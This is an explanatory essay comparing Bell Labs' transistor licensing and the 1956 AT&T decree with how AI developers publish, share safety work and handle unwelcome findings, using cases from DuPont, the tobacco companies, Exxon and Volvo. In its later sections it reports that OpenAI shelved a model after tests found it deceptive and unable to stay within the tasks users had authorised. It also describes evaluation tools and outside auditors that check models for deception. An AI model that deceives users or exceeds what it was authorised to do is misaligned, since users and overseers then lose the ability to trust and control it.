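Nagler and colleagues measured the effect of the licences by comparing Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often up to 1952. After licensing began, later patents cited Bell's much more often than the comparison patents, especially in other fields of technology. Companies that had attended the symposium increased their follow-on inventions most relative to their earlier patenting, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. The cut in royalties brought no further increase.

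No ordinary patent closely matches the transistor, so the three economists also compared the effect of the same patents across fields, and got similar results. The study suggests that permission and teaching mattered more than a few percentage points in royalties.

### The 1956 decree

The government's lawsuit ended on 24 January 1956 in a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which the company accepts conditions. The Justice Department had wanted to separate AT&T from its subsidiary Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this, and AT&T kept the subsidiary.

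In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents royalty-free to almost any company that asked, and its later patents at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's price.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The method and estimates below come from their 2017 working paper of the same title. They followed 4,533 patents that Bell had received before 1949, because Bell might have changed what it patented once the lawsuit began. They compared these with 70,180 patents from other owners, matched by year, field and number of citations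 up to 1949.

From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents at almost the same rate. They then began to cite Bell's patents more often. In the working paper, this difference begins in 1955, which is plausible because AT&T had proposed a licensing settlement in 1954. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's note on the published article, dates it to 1956. The gap closed around 1960, about when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

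Before the change, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.179 times a year. Citations fall as patents age, and those of the comparison patents fell by 0.064 a year. Without the decree, Bell's patents would therefore have received about 0.115 citations a year. They actually received about 0.135, so the increase was

**(0.135 − 0.115) / 0.115 ≈ 17%**

If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, it amounted to a modest total of about 940 extra citations in six years, and a citation is only a rough sign that one invention built on another. The working paper's upper limit for the value of the extra patents is $5.7 billion, which assumes that nobody would have made the later inventions without Bell's.

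Young, small companies and individual inventors gained most. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had agreements to share patents with Bell, and their citations did not rise. This is good evidence that the decree caused the increase, because a general boom in Bell's fields would have raised those four companies' citations too.

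About 42 percent of the patents were mainly useful in telecommunications, where Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other manufacturers could not sell telephones and had little use for free patents on them.

The decree did little harm to Bell Labs. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T's research spending kept pace with its revenue. This was largely because, under regulation, telephone customers paid for the research whether or not it earned royalties. Bell shifted its work towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. It also seems to have delayed patents that were close to publication, because any patent published after the decree could still earn royalties.

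The public therefore owed part of its benefit from Bell Labs to the government. AT&T chose to license the transistor, but it did so during a lawsuit that threatened to break it up, and it gave up royalties on its other patents only as part of the settlement. Because of the ban on other businesses, AT&T could not easily sell its Unix operating system as a computer product, so it licensed the code cheaply to universities, and programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere developed it further.

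An order like the 1956 decree would be riskier for a company without AT&T's guaranteed income. A developer that expected to give away everything it found would have less reason to pay for research. The decree limited this problem by making only existing patents free.

### Scientists who left Bell

Gordon Teal, who had grown Bell's large germanium crystals, left for Texas Instruments in 1952 and helped it mass-produce transistors. William Shockley left a few years later to found a semiconductor company in California. He managed it badly, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, later founded Intel.

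Moore directly connected Bell's liberal licensing to the departures of Teal and Shockley. This is one participant's view, but the mechanism is plausible. A scientist who knows how to make transistors has much less reason to start or join a small company if a former employer's patents can stop it from selling transistors.

Location helped as well, because California courts generally refuse to enforce noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after they leave. Google DeepMind is based in London, where such agreements can be enforceable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some people who leave the company have to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Google called its terms standard. AI changes so quickly that much of what a researcher knows may be out of date before a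 new employer can use it.

### What AI companies publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) says the report drew on seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

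According to a summary by Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the process saved wasted effort because researchers learned early what they could publish. It added that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help its rivals most. Six months is a long delay in this field.

The other two companies had already restricted what they published about their main models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design and training data out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same month that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

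*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes a wider study led by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis. The study covered 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion each and counted papers whose first or corresponding author worked for the company. Over half the companies had none. OpenAI's papers drew nearly 40 percent of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

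The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies publish much of their research. It also provides little information about Google DeepMind, which belongs to a listed company. It is better evidence that these companies avoid journals and conferences than that they keep everything secret.

Patents explain part of the difference from Bell. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed told the newspaper that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little by publishing. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, said nobody pays Google for it. Bell could explain the transistor in public and still collect royalties. An AI company protects a training method mainly by keeping it secret, so it can lose the whole advantage by publishing.

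Companies are more open about alignment, and they give away tools as well as papers. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for studying the inner workings of its downloadable Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 percent as much compute as training one of the models, and few universities could have supplied that much. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another, and a third checks the transcripts for deception, flattery and other faults.

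Rivals use this work, as Anthropic did when it gave its automated researchers OpenAI's weak-to-strong problem. OpenAI's disclosure of the July 2026 break-ins probably did more for safety than many papers, because it prompted Anthropic to look for its own and showed it where to look.

Publishing also helps the companies, because tools such as Gemma Scope and Petri attract recruits and encourage outside researchers to work on problems the companies care about. Outsiders seldom get enough detail to repeat an experiment on a company's strongest model. They can run the same method on a smaller, downloadable model and hope the result carries over.

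### Outside organisations and the METR redactions

Some alignment researchers leave companies to found independent organisations. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start an evaluation group within the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI. The group became independent in December 2023 as METR. Others are still founding such organisations, including Sequent Research, which began in June 2026.

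An outside organisation can publish without asking a research director, and its staff do not depend on a developer for their salaries. But while Shockley could buy silicon and continue his work after leaving Bell Labs, an alignment researcher who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its unreleased models. To study those models, an outside organisation has to negotiate with the developer, which can then limit what the organisation publishes.

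METR's assessment of AI development at Anthropic shows what such a bargain can involve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal results for released and unreleased models, along with data on compute and staffing. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

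Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where Anthropic had removed material and say whether a finding depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate, that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, changes with the method used. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The range runs from an acceleration that would hardly matter to one that would be alarming, and readers cannot fully check why METR settled near the middle.

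The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

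A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

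The two reasons in the letter are hard to separate. Anything that would help a rival build stronger models is also worth money to Anthropic, so the company would want to withhold it even if it cared nothing about safety. The public also has an interest in keeping some of it secret, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence that covers. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation of that evidence.

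Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. However, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a good deal that no one had required. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but found its 186 pages full of new information, some of it alarming. His assessment was conditional on the company not having silently left out the worst.

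### Cooperation and competition law

Frontier developers can also share safety work with each other without publishing it. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models and published the results. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, as Yildirim reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

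Competition law could limit this cooperation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that share a test for deception can each still release whatever they like. But if they agree to slow down together, customers get fewer or weaker models, and some legal experts think a court could treat this as an illegal restriction of output.

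The companies disagree about how serious the problem is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government to mediate or at least enable cooperation, through a standards body or waivers from antitrust law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, did not expect to need a waiver, and pointed out that airlines already share sensitive safety information. The Obama administration had also made clear that companies could share information to defend against cyberattacks. Both examples support exchanging warnings and test results much better than they support a joint pause.

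Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to give AI companies an antitrust exemption for safety work. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because each could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name".

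Gomez has an obvious interest in the matter, but the worry has a precedent. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties, much as one might want AI developers to share safety methods. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the controls. The defendants settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. If companies agree that none of them will gain an advantage from a safety device, each has little reason to install it first.

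AI developers could reduce this danger by sharing their findings and letting each company decide for itself how to act on them. They could also share the findings with smaller developers and outside researchers. A joint slowdown would probably need a government to set the terms, because the public could not easily tell whether companies had agreed to it for safety or for profit.

### Methods that every developer should use

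When another company used Bell's work without paying, AT&T's shareholders lost possible income and the public usually gained. The interests of shareholders and the public conflict less in alignment research. A method that stops models from deceiving their users benefits the public most when every developer uses it, and the company that invented it may lose few customers by giving it away.

In the earlier example, four developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If one developer invents a method that cuts its own risk to 1 percent and keeps it secret, that chance falls only to about 15 percent. If all four use the method, it falls to about 4 percent, so most of the benefit comes from competitors adopting it.

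Publication alone will not bring about that adoption, because a rival may lack the staff to adapt the method or may not want to pay for the extra compute. Bell's symposium is a useful model because the companies that received teaching as well as patents responded most strongly relative to their size as inventors. Developers could send researchers to help one another implement a safety method, as Bell's engineers helped its licensees.

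After 1956, free patents did not help telephone manufacturers that AT&T shut out of the market. Alignment researchers outside AI companies have a somewhat similar problem, because free papers are of limited use to people who cannot test the methods on frontier models. Access to these models may help them more than many additional papers would.

Some alignment results also show how to build stronger models, so publishing them openly may be a mistake. Training on human feedback made chatbots useful as well as better behaved. When a company repairs training tasks that reward cheating, the model may cheat less and also learn the intended skill better. A system of AI agents that does alignment research could do capability research with few changes. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told China Science Daily that both open and secret research may speed up models that cause serious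 social and safety problems. But keeping results secret does not slow a company's own progress, and it may leave rivals with weaker safety methods.

A company also has options between full publication and secrecy. It can publish a warning about a kind of failure but leave out the training details. It can also share a method privately with the few developers that already have comparable models. This brings the safety benefit to the most dangerous systems and gives less help to everyone else, but it also strengthens the leading companies against newcomers. Delaying publication is simpler, but other developers would be training new models without the method during those months.

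A government order to share safety methods would be harder to write than the 1956 decree. Bell's patents had numbers, and Congress could print a list of them. A safety method may be a few lines in a company's training code, next to lines that make the model more capable, and only the company's engineers may know which is which. Each developer now decides for itself which results are too useful to rivals to release, and it has a commercial reason to withhold too many. An outside evaluator could check those decisions if developers let it read the unreleased work and report how much they had withheld for each reason.

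## When the findings are bad for business

AT&T paid for the research that produced the transistor and benefited from the result. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain's success in making germanium amplify a signal did not force the company to withdraw any telephones. Alignment research also produces useful methods, but sometimes researchers find that a model deceives its users or ignores the limits its developers set. The right response may be to delay the model, change it or never release it, which loses money for the company that funded the research.

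Hazard laboratories, which study the harm their own company's products do, are a better guide than Bell Labs to how companies treat bad news, because their findings constantly conflicted with the company's business interests and Bell Labs' findings rarely did.

### Suppression and disclosure before AI

The nearest case at Bell was the answering machine, which AT&T's executives kept off the market. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) takes details of the case from Mark Clark's history. Clarence Hickman's machine had worked in field trials in 1934 and endangered no one, but AT&T guessed that it would lose calls. Company memoranda warned that people would stop using the telephone to negotiate or to discuss anything illegal or immoral. AT&T also wanted no devices on its lines that it did not control. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes Clark as writing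 that upper management hid the engineers' successes. Nobody offered Americans a magnetic answering machine until 1953.

In 1932 Wilhelm Hueper, a pathologist at the University of Pennsylvania, warned DuPont's president that the company's dye workers would develop bladder cancer, as dye workers in Europe had. According to *Workers Died of Dyes* (Nabavizadeh, Amend and Breyer, 2021), DuPont first concluded that it had no cases. About four months later its medical director told Hueper that it had 26.

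In 1934 Hueper joined DuPont's new Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology to look for the cause. Other scientists had failed to produce bladder cancer in rabbits and mice. Hueper used dogs because he thought their bodies processed dye chemicals much as human bodies do. He gave 16 dogs beta-naphthylamine, one of the suspected chemicals, for two to three years, and 13 developed bladder tumours. He also visited the dye plant and reported that chemicals lay all over it. Executives then restricted his access to the plant, obstructed publication of his results and, in late 1937, dismissed him.

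Hueper's results appeared in a journal in 1938 anyway, but DuPont went on making and using the chemical until 1955. The company later said that 339 of the 2,000 exposed workers, or 17 percent, had developed bladder cancer, but it had not tracked workers who left. Publication did not protect these workers, because no federal agency yet had general power to limit what they breathed or touched.

By 1955 DuPont knew that another chemical, ortho-toluidine, caused bladder cancer in laboratory animals, and it protected its own staff. It did not warn Goodyear at the time, which later bought the chemical from DuPont for almost forty years to make a tyre additive, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant* (2013).

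Two tobacco companies closed laboratories. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a confidential memo from December 1969, which mentions that rats at R.J. Reynolds had developed emphysema after exposure to as many as 500 cigarettes. In March 1970 Reynolds ordered 26 researchers to hand their notebooks to its legal department and then fired them. One of them, Joseph Bumgarner, testified that he strongly suspected the company feared a court could demand their work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996), a lawyer for Reynolds answered that the laboratory had mostly served the company's other businesses and that they no longer needed it.

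Bumgarner's suspicion has some support. The Los Angeles Times' *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files* (1998) quotes another memo from 1969, in which a Reynolds scientist assured a company lawyer that removing reports from the research files would not be difficult if lawsuits made it necessary. The memo shows how the company thought about research and lawsuits, but not why it closed that laboratory.

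The evidence about Philip Morris is better. In 1980 the company hired Victor DeNoble to find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same effect on the brain but less effect on the heart. He found one promising candidate, and he and his colleague Paul Mele also showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes a visit in November 1983 by the company's president and one of its lawyers. The president asked whether the experiment meant that nicotine was addictive, and the lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

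On 5 April 1984 a manager told DeNoble to stop all his experiments that day and kill the animals. DeNoble was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the next week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date, and in 1985 the company refused him permission to publish. He did not testify to Congress about the research until 1994.

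A scientific journal accepted one of DeNoble's papers in 1983, but its editor later said that Philip Morris forced DeNoble to withdraw it, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. The company denied that it had suppressed the results or found nicotine addictive, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. But DeNoble testified that his managers encouraged him to publish only one study, which found that rats behaved no differently after they stopped receiving nicotine. That result helped the company argue that nicotine was not addictive. Philip Morris also continued animal research elsewhere. *Project Mix Reconsidered*, an analysis of documents that came out in litigation, describes routine rodent studies at its laboratories in Germany and Belgium during the 1980s.

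In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She also found that the government had not proved that the companies chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

### Exxon's projections and Volvo's seat belt

Exxon let its scientists publish findings about the harm its products could do. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers every known projection of global warming that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, 16 in all, from seven internal memos and five journal papers. It counts a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain its difference from the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 were accurate, or 63 percent. Some graphs contained several projections,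 and counting each graph or table once gives 10 out of 12, or 83 percent. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, in line with independent scientists' projections.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares it with a forecast of no warming at all:

**skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no warming)**

If a scientist projects 1.0°C of warming and the temperature rises by 0.8°C, the projection is off by 0.2°C, while a forecast of no warming is off by 0.8°C. The projection's error is 75 percent smaller, so its skill score is 75 percent. Exxon's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

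In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, nevertheless wrote that science did not yet understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Two of the study's three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their choice of public statements. The calculations are easier to trust, because anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record. Exxon's case shows that a company can run a good laboratory, let it publish, and still mislead the public about the laboratory's findings.

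Volvo is the usual example of a company that did the opposite. Its engineer Nils Bohlin developed a belt that crossed both the chest and the hips and fastened with one hand. Volvo began fitting it in 1959, patented it and let other carmakers use it without paying. In 1967 Bohlin published a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. Unbelted people had died in crashes at speeds as low as 12 miles an hour, but no one wearing the belt had died in a crash below 60.

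Bohlin's figures also showed that people died in Volvos. The company could publish them comfortably because it already had a remedy that added little to the price of a car and made its cars more attractive. A safe cigarette would have been harder for a tobacco company to advertise. Saunders and Levine describe how Liggett & Myers developed a cigarette in the 1960s and 1970s that caused less cancer in mice, then abandoned it. Its assistant research director, James Mold, said managers feared that selling the new cigarette would amount to admitting the old ones were harmful.

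### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Who held the evidence | Could outsiders check it? | What acting would have cost | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, magnetic recording | AT&T | No | Some calls, executives feared | Shelved the machine |
| DuPont, dye chemical | DuPont, then journal readers | The dog study, but not conditions in the plant | One ingredient | Dismissed Hueper, and stopped production 18 years later |
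| Philip Morris, nicotine | Philip Morris | Only after a decade | Its main defence in court | Closed the laboratory |
| Exxon, warming | Exxon and journal readers | Yes | Sales of its main product | Published the science and cast doubt on it in public |
| Volvo, seat belt | Volvo, then journal readers | Yes | The price of a belt | Fitted it and let rivals copy it |

How long outsiders remained ignorant depended on who owned the data. Philip Morris could empty a laboratory in a week because it owned everything in it, whereas DuPont could dismiss Hueper but could not stop other scientists from feeding the same chemical to dogs. The cases of the dye workers and Exxon show that outside checks were not enough by themselves. What management stood to gain or lose fits the five outcomes best, but five famous cases cannot establish a rule, and companies that quietly fix a fault leave no scandal for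 historians to study. Starting with about forty reports of suppressed technology, Saunders and Levine tried to build a model that would predict suppression, but gave up because too many circumstances mattered.

DuPont's later conduct over chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, is a useful comparison because it involves the same company. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, advertised in 1975 that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but then disputed the evidence for years. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase the gases out, days after a scientific panel had linked them to ozone loss. By then the science had improved, but a phase-out would also cost DuPont much less, because governments had agreed on a treaty that would restrict its rivals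 too and the company was developing substitutes to sell.

Liability, the risk of having to pay for harm, can push a company to repair a fault or to avoid looking for it. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of repairing it first. The model has a hidden fault with a 2 percent chance of causing an accident, for which courts would award $10 billion. The expected damages are $200 million, so a company interested only in profit releases the model. If courts triple the award when a company knew about the fault, the expected damages rise to $600 million and the company makes the repair. But it would do better by never testing for the fault, because it could then release the model with expected damages of only $200 million.

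Tobacco companies behaved as if they had done this calculation. After 1975, according to Mold, lawyers at Liggett attended every meeting about the safer cigarette and collected the notes. Lawsuits made much of the industry's research public, but this took decades, and the companies resisted. The U.S. Department of Justice records that in 2004 a court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents. Liability encourages a company to study its products only if the law also punishes it for not studying them.

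### Bias without suppression

A company can influence research without hiding anything. Medicine has the best evidence of how often this happens. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies of the question. These studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

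Trials sponsored by a drug or device manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the difference in results as moderate in quality and the evidence for the difference in conclusions as low.

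Sponsored trials scored as well as other trials on most standard checks of method, and better on hiding from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other trials. A sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and checking a single published trial would reveal neither choice. Part of the difference in results may have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

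The difference persists in newer research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry money, although industry-sponsored studies were still more likely to draw conclusions that favoured the drug. Companies have good reason to want accurate results at that stage, because a company that overestimates a drug's benefits in animals risks wasting a fortune on human trials.

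An AI company likewise needs to know privately what its model will do, even if it would prefer to tell the public something more reassuring. The drug trials are therefore a reason to trust a developer's measurements more than its summary of them. Otherwise, they are weak evidence about safety teams. Cochrane's comparison of harms, the one closest to a safety team's work, had only four papers and a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction. Many safety researchers also joined their companies to find faults. Hundreds of drugs have both sponsored and independent trials, whereas almost nobody outside a developer can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

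Developers' tests can also mislead even when the results are unbiased. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that tests before release may not represent how companies use their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his point that developers often run new models internally without the safeguards they add for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models were running without those safeguards during the 2026 break-ins. These companies had protected the public better than themselves and the outsiders their tests could reach, whereas DuPont protected its own staff better than its customers' workers.

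### Decisions to withhold a model

AI companies have sometimes held back models because of what their researchers found, but their promises to do so have been less reliable. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. That November, critics cited the decision in a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

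Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause may not reduce the danger if the company's customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. But a promise to pause is worth most when it is expensive to keep, and Anthropic gave up its promise when competition made it expensive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As with DuPont's 1975 advertisement, the company making the promise also judges the evidence.

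Amodei also argues that responsible conduct can be good for business. When people join Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, AI developers are closer to Volvo's position than to Philip Morris's. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though as its chief executive he is not a neutral judge.

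In April 2026 Anthropic did give up some sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the restriction cost it about two months of general sales. The restriction also advertised the model's capabilities, and the danger was that people might misuse the model, not that it might disobey them.

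OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about alignment research. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Whereas Philip Morris had concealed DeNoble's results, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said publicly that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

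Acting was also in OpenAI's own interest, since another serious incident so soon after the break-ins would have badly damaged the company. The delay was short, ending when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Outsiders know little about how far the first model fell below the standard or whether the second cleared it comfortably. They also cannot count the models that companies released despite bad results, so a few known refusals to release a model do not show how often a safety team's objections succeed.

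On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. A developer can still earn a great deal from an internal model by using it to speed up research, so withholding it from release is a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

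### Employees who speak out

DeNoble's lifelong agreement had a close parallel at OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

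Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI that same month and written publicly that products had taken priority over safety. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who warn the public about risks when internal channels have failed. Hueper and DeNoble had no protection comparable to the California law that, since January 2026, has covered employees who assess catastrophic risks at large developers and report them to the authorities.

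Safety staff continue to resign, and not only from OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and published a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. Outsiders can learn from a resignation that an informed person objected, but they rarely learn what the evidence was, because former employees must still keep technical information confidential. People who leave are also not a representative sample of safety staff, since staff who are satisfied, or who think they can do more good by staying, don't write resignation letters.

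Companies can also put pressure on researchers over milder findings. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was turning into advocacy. Others told the magazine that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this. The research was about jobs, not alignment, but a company reluctant to publish bad news about jobs may be at least as reluctant to disclose a fault in its main product.

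### Boards, evaluators and auditors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose, so its directors may act on findings that are bad for business. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue the directors for balancing the two badly. The duty therefore does much more to protect directors who want to delay a model than to make reluctant directors delay one.

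The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board has more power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees can also remove the directors they elect, but their shares carry no vote on other shareholder matters. They could therefore replace directors who ignored a serious warning, but only after the directors had made their decision, and only if someone told the trustees about the warning.

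OpenAI's history shows that a board needs the support of staff and investors to use its formal powers. In November 2023 the company was controlled by a non-profit board with no duty to enrich investors. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not about a particular safety test, so it does not show what would happen if a board acted on a clear and frightening result.

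Placing outside evaluators inside the company addresses a different weakness, which is that only the company has the evidence. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them. If Philip Morris had had such an evaluator, someone not on its payroll would have seen the rats pressing the lever. An evaluator's value then depends on whom they may tell. Anthropic removed important evidence from METR's published assessment, so readers still depend partly on the company. If evaluators had the right to report everything to a regulator in confidence, the company could keep its trade secrets but couldn't suppress a result.

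Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Companies that already have safety teams, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, may not have to change much. The commitment to form a safety team would matter more if it gave the team its own compute and the right to take objections to the board without going through the executives responsible for a release.

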